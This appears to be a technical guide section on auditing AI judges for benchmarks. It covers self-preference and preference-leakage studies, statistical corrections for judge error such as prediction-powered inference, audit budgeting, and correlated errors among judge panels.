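| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
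| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined remedy had the best result on MT-Bench, 71.0%, compared with 69.5% for Claude with the same remedy. That difference is well within the margin of error, so Flash was about as good as Claude at about a fifteenth of the price per verdict. Only the combined remedy's gains for Claude and Flash passed both of the study's statistical tests after allowing for the number of comparisons.

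The swap raised every judge's score on MT-Bench and lowered every judge's score on LLMBar. Ties probably explain most of this. People called a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while four of the judges did so on only 3% or 4%. Turning conflicting verdicts into ties brought those judges closer to the human pattern. LLMBar pairs always have a better answer, so each new tie was a mistake. An operator whose test has no genuine ties should settle conflicting verdicts some other way, perhaps by asking the judge again.

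Better agreement didn't mean less bias. The combined remedy raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. It also increased the preference for longer answers in every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4o's score going from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced style bias more, cutting Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but it raised GPT-4o's length bias to +0.26. After applying a remedy, an auditor has to repeat all the bias tests, including those for biases the remedy wasn't meant to affect.

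### Separating self-preference from a better answer

Self-preference is harder to test, because the tester can't change an answer's author while keeping everything else the same. If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time, those answers may simply be better.

Panickssery and colleagues provided much of the early evidence. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. For any two of these models, their preferences for their own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%, so at least one model overrated its own summaries. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, self-preference rose with recognition. They suspected that recognition caused self-preference but acknowledged that the correlation couldn't prove it.

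On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also favoured whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. But leaving names out of the prompt won't prevent bias if the judge responds to the text itself.

Questions with known answers can be used to tell favouritism from good judgement. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models each judged their own answers against those of the same seven rivals. The analysis included only cases where one answer was right and the other wrong.

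Suppose the judge's own answer is right in 200 of these cases and the rival's is right in 20. The judge picks its own answer in 195 of the 200 and in 17 of the 20. Of its 212 votes for itself, 92% went to a correct answer, which Chen and colleagues call legitimate self-preference. But when the judge was wrong and the rival right, it still voted for itself 85% of the time, which they call harmful self-preference. A report that gave only the first figure would make the judge look fair, and one that gave only the second would make it look extremely biased.

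Real judges showed the same combination. On the mathematics problems, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were correct. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but on the mathematics and multiple-choice questions they were more likely to vote for the wrong answers they did give.

A model that has just got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

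Self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

If a judge chooses another model's wrong answer as readily as its own, it is a poor judge of that question, but it isn't favouring itself. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with a control for this, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

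The remaining self-preference was sometimes large. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 percentage points for the smallest model tested to 19 for the largest. It was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B. The last two figures are based on only 50 and 58 questions, because strong models make few mistakes to study.

For the news summaries, by contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were around 20 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's when the control was in place. This result considerably weakens the 2024 evidence, although the new study relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior.

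The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out a long analysis first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter control, found no consistent benefit, and self-preference in the Qwen models tended to increase. Step-by-step reasoning may still be worth using for accuracy, but an operator shouldn't count on it to make a judge impartial.

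### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

Essays and advice have no answer key, so a tester needs some other measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three outside models as the standard. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses outside judges, but to find answers of equal quality.

Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored each answer out of ten. If two answers to the same request scored within a quarter point of each other, the researchers treated them as equal. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models. It judged every pair in both orders, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times.

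A judge that often flips will rarely choose any answer twice, so the researchers needed a baseline. They gave the same judge pairs of equal answers by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and measured how often the judge chose it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat, made by the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points.

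Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Higher-quality models were not reliably fairer.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could judge competently, using 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and only DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B fell in between. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, did little better than guessing and rarely chose the same answer when the order was reversed. The prompt required a single-letter reply, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

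The baseline does less to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers or a certain style, than Yang and colleagues claim. Each outside answer takes a turn as the target, so a preference for bullet points helps one answer in a pair as much as it hurts the other, and the effect cancels out of the baseline. If LongCat favors bullet points and also writes more of them than its rivals, the test will count that as self-preference. LongCat gains the extra wins in a ranking either way, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. Putting all the answers in one format might correct for a layout that LongCat both favors and uses, but not for a preference for something deeper in the text.

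Judgments of equal quality are also approximate. The two outside judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.66, and these judges may have their own preferences. When three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, concentrating on difficult cases, they agreed with the automated labels on 79.8% of pairs.

To reduce this bias, the researchers had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as its verdict. This cut the bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with strong self-preference. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average.

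### Rubrics, relatives and human references

Judges can still show favouritism when they grade with detailed rubrics, which should leave less room for it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on HealthBench, where each answer earns points for meeting specific medical criteria. Google's small Gemma-4B model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points relative to the others, and Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models too. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. Criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, produced comparatively little bias.

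An auditor with a human reference set can test directly whether a judge favours its own answers or those of models in its family. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians grade 19,000 short answers written by five models. Nine AI judges, including those five, graded the same answers. Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other families did. In five of six comparisons between different models in the same family, the judge also favoured the other model's answers. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as closely as individual physicians did, with a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709. A judge that agrees closely with humans overall therefore still needs to be tested for family bias.

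The auditor compares the judge's scores with human scores for each ranked developer's answers, and checks whether the judge overrates its own maker's answers relative to the other developers'. Scoring the same answers with a second judge from another company helps show whether the difference comes from the first judge or from something unusual about the answers.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model built by another developer. Many developers train their models on answers written by another company's model. If that model, or a related one, later acts as the judge, it may reward habits that the new model picked up in training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the resulting inflation of scores "preference leakage".

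In one test for bias, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, was trained on each set of answers. Each copy was a "student" of the model that wrote its training data. The students then competed in pairs, with their two teachers as judges.

Suppose GPT-4o, as judge, gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o gave its student 20% more wins than the average. If Gemini also gives its own student 20% more wins than the average, the preference leakage score for the pair is 20%.

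The pair of GPT-4o and Gemini had a leakage score of 23.6%, which rose to 27.9% when the students were copies of a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B. Llama and Gemini as a pair scored 16.4% with the smaller students and 21.9% with the larger ones. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage, at −0.1% and 1.7%. Leakage therefore depends on which models are involved, and an auditor can't assume it is present.

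Closer relationships produced more of it. The figures below are for Mistral students and the GPT–Gemini pairing.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method also affected the score. Training the student to imitate the teacher's answers gave the 23.6%. When the teacher only chose between pairs of the student's own answers, and the student trained on those choices, the score fell to 5.2%. Leakage also grew with the share of teacher-written text in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared.

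Judges generally couldn't identify their own students' writing, and their accuracy was close to guessing. But a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, against 33% by chance, so the students had recognisable habits, many of them stylistic. After another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT–Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting cues had nearly the same effect. An operator that has already dealt with style bias may therefore have reduced leakage too.

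Evidence from real leaderboards is weak. Li and colleagues compared rankings by human voters with those on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 was the judge. Three versions of Vicuna, a model related to GPT-4 through its training data, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher when GPT-4 judged. The shift is small, involves only three old models, and could be due to other differences between the two leaderboards.

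Li and colleagues also used human-labelled comparisons to test ways of reducing the bias. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model than its opponent. The gap was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with a prompt intended to reduce the bias. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. The best method reduced it to 7.3 by estimating the bias from a separate set of examples and adjusting the judge's scores.

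### Why this bearing on the maker matters

Any developer can lose points to position, length or style bias, but self-preference benefits the company that made the judge. When that company also has a model in the ranking, as OpenAI does when GPT-5.4 grades HealthBench Professional, an error in the judge can give it a commercial advantage. The company is well placed to find such an error because it knows the judge best, but it would then have to publish a finding that lowers its own score.

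A judge may also be biased against its own maker's models. If a judge behaved as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the study of twenty models, Anthropic would have reason to complain about a ranking that used it. Only a test can establish which way a judge is biased, and the test will be more convincing if somebody without a model in the ranking chooses the answers, runs the judge and reports the result.

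A judge may favour a ranked model even if the judge's developer has no models in the ranking, because the ranked model may have been trained on the judge's answers. Most developers don't disclose their training data. An outside auditor can look for unexplained high scores for particular models, but would need training records that only the developers hold to establish the cause.

Judges are also open to deliberate manipulation, which tests on ordinary answers may not reveal.

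## Correcting scores for the judge's errors

An auditor who knows how often a judge passes wrong answers and fails right ones can correct much of the resulting error in a score with arithmetic. Medical researchers have used this method since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

### From the judged score back to the true one

Let t be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge passes correct answers at the rate s and wrong answers at the rate 1 − c, so on average:

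Judged score = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)

Suppose s is 0.9 and c is 0.7. The judge then fails one in ten correct answers and passes three in ten wrong ones.

| True accuracy | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Judged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% |

The judge scores the weak model too high because that model gives many wrong answers, some of which the judge mistakenly passes. It scores the strong model too low because it mistakenly fails some of that model's many correct answers. The two kinds of error cancel out only when a model's true accuracy is 75%.

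Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend rearranging the formula to recover the true accuracy:

t = (judged score + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the weak model this gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.6 = 20%. For the strong one it gives 0.54 / 0.6 = 90%.

The denominator, s + c − 1, is the share of a real gap between two models that remains in the judge's scores. Here it is 0.6, so a real gap of 10 points appears as 6. For the lenient judge in the earlier validation example it was 0.27, which is why a gap of 15 points shrank to 4. If it is zero, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and no formula can recover the models' true scores from its verdicts.

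The correction can also produce impossible scores. If this judge passed 93% of a model's answers, the formula would put the true accuracy at 105%. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the same formula to scores for the judges' own accuracy and got values above 100% in 30 of 35 cases. Lee and colleagues' code caps such results at 100%, which makes them look plausible. An auditor should check the uncapped figure, because a value well above 100% suggests that the error rates used in the correction don't apply to the answers being scored.

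The error rates have to come from human grades or some other trusted reference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for pairwise comparisons, an operator can't remove a bias such as a preference for long answers by modelling the judge's verdicts alone, because the verdicts look the same whether longer answers are better or the judge just likes length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every split between quality and bias fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many verdicts didn't help.

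### Two equal models, one from the judge's family

The accuracy of a ranking depends mainly on whether the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers from each. But the judge passes 40% of the wrong answers from A, which belongs to its own model family, and only 20% of those from B.

A scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 75%, and B scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 69%. The judge therefore puts A six percentage points ahead of B, even though the two models are equally good.

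An auditor who pools the human-graded answers from both models will find that the judge passes 30% of wrong answers, and will use a specificity of 0.7 for both. Estimating specificity separately for each model gives 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Judged score | 75% | 69% | 6 |
| After one pooled correction | 75% | 65% | 10 |
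| After separate corrections | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The pooled correction widens the false gap. It treats the six points as what remains of a real difference that the judge shrank, so it divides them by 0.6 to scale them back up. Only the separate corrections remove the gap, and they require human grades for each model.

Scores need correcting even when the judge agrees well with people overall. The judge in the example agrees with people on 84% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61. Yet if each model had answered 2,000 questions, the six-point gap would be highly significant in a standard test on the raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many biased judges to measure how often such tests find a difference that isn't there. The rate should be 5%, but with pass or fail verdicts it could be about 37% even at a kappa of 0.81. Arawjo therefore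 recommends correcting the scores whatever the level of agreement.

### How certain a corrected score is

Suppose a judge passes 72% of a model's answers to 1,000 questions. People also grade the model's answers to another 200 questions, drawn at random from the same test, and find 140 correct and 60 wrong. The judge passes 126 of the 140 correct answers and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. Correcting for these errors gives the model a score of 70%.

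The usual margin of error for the 72% is 2.8 points either way. That reflects only the luck of which 1,000 questions the model faced. The auditor has also estimated the judge's error rates from a small sample, and another 200 answers would have given somewhat different rates. Lee and colleagues use an interval that counts both sources of uncertainty:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

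Here p is the judged score, n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human sample. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The full method also adjusts each term slightly for small samples. In the example, the margin is 9.4 points, more than three times the usual one. Most of it comes from the human sample, so having the judge grade a million more answers would reduce it only to 8.2 points.

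The auditor would have done better to ignore the judge and use only the 200 human grades, which would have given 70% with a margin of 6.4 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the human grades alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90% and the supply of judged answers is unlimited, the corrected judge is more precise for models whose true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough on a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, so whether the corrected judge does better depends on the task as well as the judge.

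### Prediction-powered inference

Much of the imprecision comes from dividing by s + c − 1. Prediction-powered inference, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the division. Instead of estimating the two error rates, it measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the same answers, and subtracts the difference:

Corrected score = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the human-graded sample

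In the example, the judge passed 144 of the 200 answers and people passed 140. The judge's pass rate was two percentage points too high, so the corrected score is 72% − 2% = 70%.

A later version adds a weight, λ, that depends on how well the judge predicts human verdicts:

Corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

This version starts from the human grades and uses the judge to check whether the sample was typical. If the judge had passed 75% of the sample but only 72% of the large set, the sample would probably have been a little easier than the large set, and the formula would lower the human average by a fraction λ of those three points. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For the judge in the example, the best value is about 0.52.

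| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judged score, uncorrected | 72% | ±2.8 points |
| 200 human grades alone | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 70% | ±9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 70% | ±5.3 points |

Only the tuned version benefits much from the judge. It makes the 200 human grades as informative as about 290 would be without a judge.

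In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction for large samples whenever the judge is imperfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each correction used only 41 to 49 votes. The sensitivity and specificity correction gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 1. The tuned method gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, intervals from the uncorrected scores never contained the true win rate.

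But those few dozen votes alone would have given an interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.26 by the textbook formula. The judges agreed with voters too weakly to add anything. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of judges for workplace tasks, adding the judges' scores in a similar way made the intervals 2% to 12% wider than with human grades alone. The judges predicted the human grades no better than a simple program based on word frequencies.

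The older correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, can work even when the human-graded answers aren't a random sample of the current model's answers, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the human grades come from last year's model, which was right only 50% of the time, and the judge would have passed 60% of its answers. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the ten-point difference from the new model's 72% and give 62%, which is eight points too low. The older correction would still give the correct 70%. An auditor using it can therefore deliberately include extra bad answers in the sample, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the current model's answers, or weights that make up for the difference.

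Prediction-powered inference works directly on marks out of ten, but Lee and colleagues' correction needs more data to go beyond pass and fail. It requires a table of how often the judge gives each possible grade for each true grade, and a rare grade may have too few examples to estimate those rates.

### Testing whether a model meets a required level

A buyer or regulator may only need to know whether a model meets a requirement, not its exact score. A hospital, for example, might want to know whether fewer than 10% of a model's answers are unsafe. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for such questions. The starting assumption is that the model fails the requirement, and the model passes the test only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. The risk of passing a model that fails the requirement is usually limited to 5%.

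Suppose the judge flags 70% of unsafe answers and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. If a model were exactly at the limit, with 10% of its answers unsafe, the judge would flag 0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 16% of them. So the hospital shouldn't compare the judge's flag rate with 10%. It should compare it with 16%, minus a safety margin:

Margin = 1.645 × √[F(1 − F)/n + L² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + (1 − L)² × s(1 − s)/m₁]

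L is the permitted failure rate, and F is the flag rate expected at that limit. The other letters have the same meanings as before, with unsafe answers counted as wrong. If the judge has graded 10,000 answers and its error rates were measured on 20 unsafe and 180 safe answers, the margin is 3.8 points. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than 12.2% of its answers.

This test is demanding because a flag rate of 12.2% corresponds to a true failure rate of only 3.7%. A model that fails 5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would usually be rejected. With 200 random human grades and no judge, the hospital could approve a model with an observed failure rate of up to about 6.5%. But with a better judge that flagged 95% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones, a model with a true failure rate of up to about 8% would have at least an even chance of passing.

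Feng and colleagues tried the test on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety. It kept wrongful approvals near 5%, and with good judges it approved more of the models that deserved it than a test using human grades alone. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still. The advantage of the new test is that it shows which kind of judge error matters most. In the hospital example, most of the margin comes from uncertainty about how often the judge flags safe answers, so grading more safe answers would help most.

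Feng and colleagues state in their abstract that the test controls wrongful approvals in finite samples, but the theorem behind it is approximate and becomes exact only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the human sample is extremely small, and a safety audit could easily involve both conditions.

### When correction fails

Correcting a judge's scores can make a ranking worse when there are too few human grades. Lee and colleagues ranked six older chatbots by win rate and checked how often the order matched the ranking from human votes. They did this for 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of the votes each time to estimate the judge's errors. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the raw scores never gave the right order, while the corrected scores did in 37 splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right in 86 splits and the corrected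 scores in only 46. GPT-4.1's raw ranking needed little correction, and the correction mostly added noise. When the researchers used 40% of the votes instead, the corrected scores were right in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61.

Arawjo suggests at least 30 human grades for each model and sets 15 as an absolute minimum. Thirty is still very few. If the judge and the human graders agree on all 30, prediction-powered inference will correct nothing, even though the judge could be wrong nearly 10% of the time.

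**Error rates that differ between models.** Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case that was worse than the invented example of the two equal models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, so their true accuracy was known. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right one. In biology, it passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, as an operator might with grades left over from an earlier model.

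The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judged scores, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
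| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma led by about five points in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind with apparent confidence. Separate corrections removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Even tuned prediction-powered inference, which correctly put Gemma ahead, overstated its lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting s + c − 1 for each model, along with the difference between models. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a small difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. In mathematics, the difference was within the margin of error, and the shared correction still produced a false winner. Close contests therefore need a separate correction for each model, even when the judge seems to treat both models alike.

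Error rates can also vary with the kind of answer. If a judge is more lenient with long answers, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the scores for long and short answers separately and then combining the results. Each extra group needs its own human grades, which brings back the problem of small samples.

**Error rates that change over time.** Suppose the judge's maker updates the judge and its specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6. An evaluated model that is still right 70% of the time will now get a judged score of 75%, up from 72%. Correcting with the old error rates will show an improvement from 70% to 75% that never happened.

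When the judge changes, the operator can recalculate its error rates without new human grading by running the new version on stored answers that people have already graded. If the ranked models change, the operator needs people to grade the new models' answers, because the judge may miss more of their mistakes and there is no other way to detect this.

These corrections all treat the human verdict as the truth, so if the graders are wrong, the correction moves the score towards their mistakes. If careful graders disagree about whether an explanation is clear, the judge doesn't have a single sensitivity or specificity. In the toxicity example from Guerdan and colleagues, the same judge would look too strict or too lenient depending on how undecided graders filled in the form.

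A partial solution is to change what the score measures. An operator can estimate how often people from a particular group, following particular instructions, would call explanations clear, even though it can't estimate the share that are truly clear. Prediction-powered inference can do this with a random sample of those people's verdicts. The score then depends on who the graders are, so the operator has to describe them wherever it publishes the result.

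## Budgeting the audit and keeping the judge repeatable

Paying people to check an AI judge costs more than running it, so most decisions about an audit's budget are about how many human grades it needs and whether something cheaper can replace some of them. The auditor also has to plan for later checks, because a judge that passes the audit may give different verdicts six months later.

### What an audit costs

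Suppose a benchmark needs 10,000 verdicts on pairs of answers. A cheap judge costs $0.001 per verdict and an expensive one $0.015, about the same spread as between two judges in Soumik's study. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of verdicts. Three people also grade each of 500 items for the human reference set. If a grade takes six minutes and graders earn $50 an hour, each grade costs $5.

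| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts from the cheap judge | 10,000 × 2 × $0.001 | $20 |
| Verdicts from the expensive judge | 10,000 × 2 × $0.015 | $300 |
| Human grades | 500 × 3 × $5 | $7,500 |

Human grading makes up 96% of the total cost even with the expensive judge, and it would exceed the judge's cost at any rate above 20 cents a grade. Specialists cost much more. Physicians paid $150 an hour and taking 15 minutes per grade would cost $56,250. The table also leaves out the auditor's own work, which would add $8,000 for two weeks at $100 an hour.

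Detailed rubrics require more verdicts, but rarely enough to change this. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria, each graded over five attempts, for a total of 6,375 verdicts per model. These would cost between $6 and $96 at the prices above.

For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) paid about $460 for 110,571 calls to 12 AI judges of school essays, or about 0.4 cents a call. The human marks came free with two public essay collections, but an auditor of a new benchmark will usually have to pay for its human marks.

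The number of human grades needed depends on their purpose. Only a few are needed to correct a judge that is too harsh overall. In Sunkavalli's study, the judges' typical error was 191 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Adjusting each judge's average to match human marks on ten essays reduced the error to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which can't be corrected by shifting all of a judge's marks by the same amount.

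A ranking needs many more audited answers, because each model needs its own correction. Five hundred answers spread over ten models is only 50 per model, and a model that is right 80% of the time will have only about ten wrong answers among its 50.

### More judges or more human grades

Since verdicts are so cheap, an auditor might hope to replace some of the people with a panel of judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for mixed panels. The team, at the AI company Cohere, combined its Command R model with two other small models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They measured how closely the panel and GPT-4 each agreed with human graders on three sets of factual questions. The figures are Cohen's kappa.

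| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. It also graded the models more evenly than any single judge did. But it was hardly better than Haiku alone, which beat it on HotpotQA. GPT-4's weak result was also due in large part to its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

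Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority will be right only 85% of the time.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how far real judges are from independence. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. The test data came from LLMBar, a second set of paired answers called PandaLM, votes from Chatbot Arena, and graded answers to technical questions. In one experiment, they asked the same judge for one, three or five votes on each item, with some randomness in its replies, and took the majority.

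On LLMBar, the correlation between a judge's errors on repeated votes was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a judge's votes on a question were always all right or all wrong. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

That judge is a poor example, because it did worse than a coin toss. Five independent votes at 46.3% accuracy would have lowered the majority's accuracy to 43%, so its flat results don't tell us much about a competent judge. The better evidence comes from the formula the researchers used to predict a jury's accuracy. It gives each question its own chance of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with two parameters:

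α = p × (1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p) × (1/ρ − 1)

Here p is the judge's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between its errors. When ρ is high, the judge gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so asking again changes little. For a judge that is right 85% of the time with an error correlation of 0.7, the formula predicts that five votes will raise accuracy to 85.6%, compared with 97% if the votes were independent. The formula's predictions had a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, while predictions that assumed independent votes were off by 7.8 and 9.3.

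Judges from different companies are less alike, but they still share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, and on two similar tasks. For each item, 100 people had already chosen a label, and Kohli treated the majority choice as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth depends on φ, the average correlation between their errors:

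Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On the first task the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The first five judges provided 90% of the benefit of all nine. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on the first task (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on the second (84.2% against 77.7%) and third (91.2% against 88.7%). But the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so an auditor needs human labels to find out which judge to use.

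Ignoring these shared errors also makes a result look too certain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. If each of the ten votes on 100 pairs, an analyst who treats the results as 1,000 independent observations will understate the variance by a factor of 2.85. The true margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as the analyst calculates.

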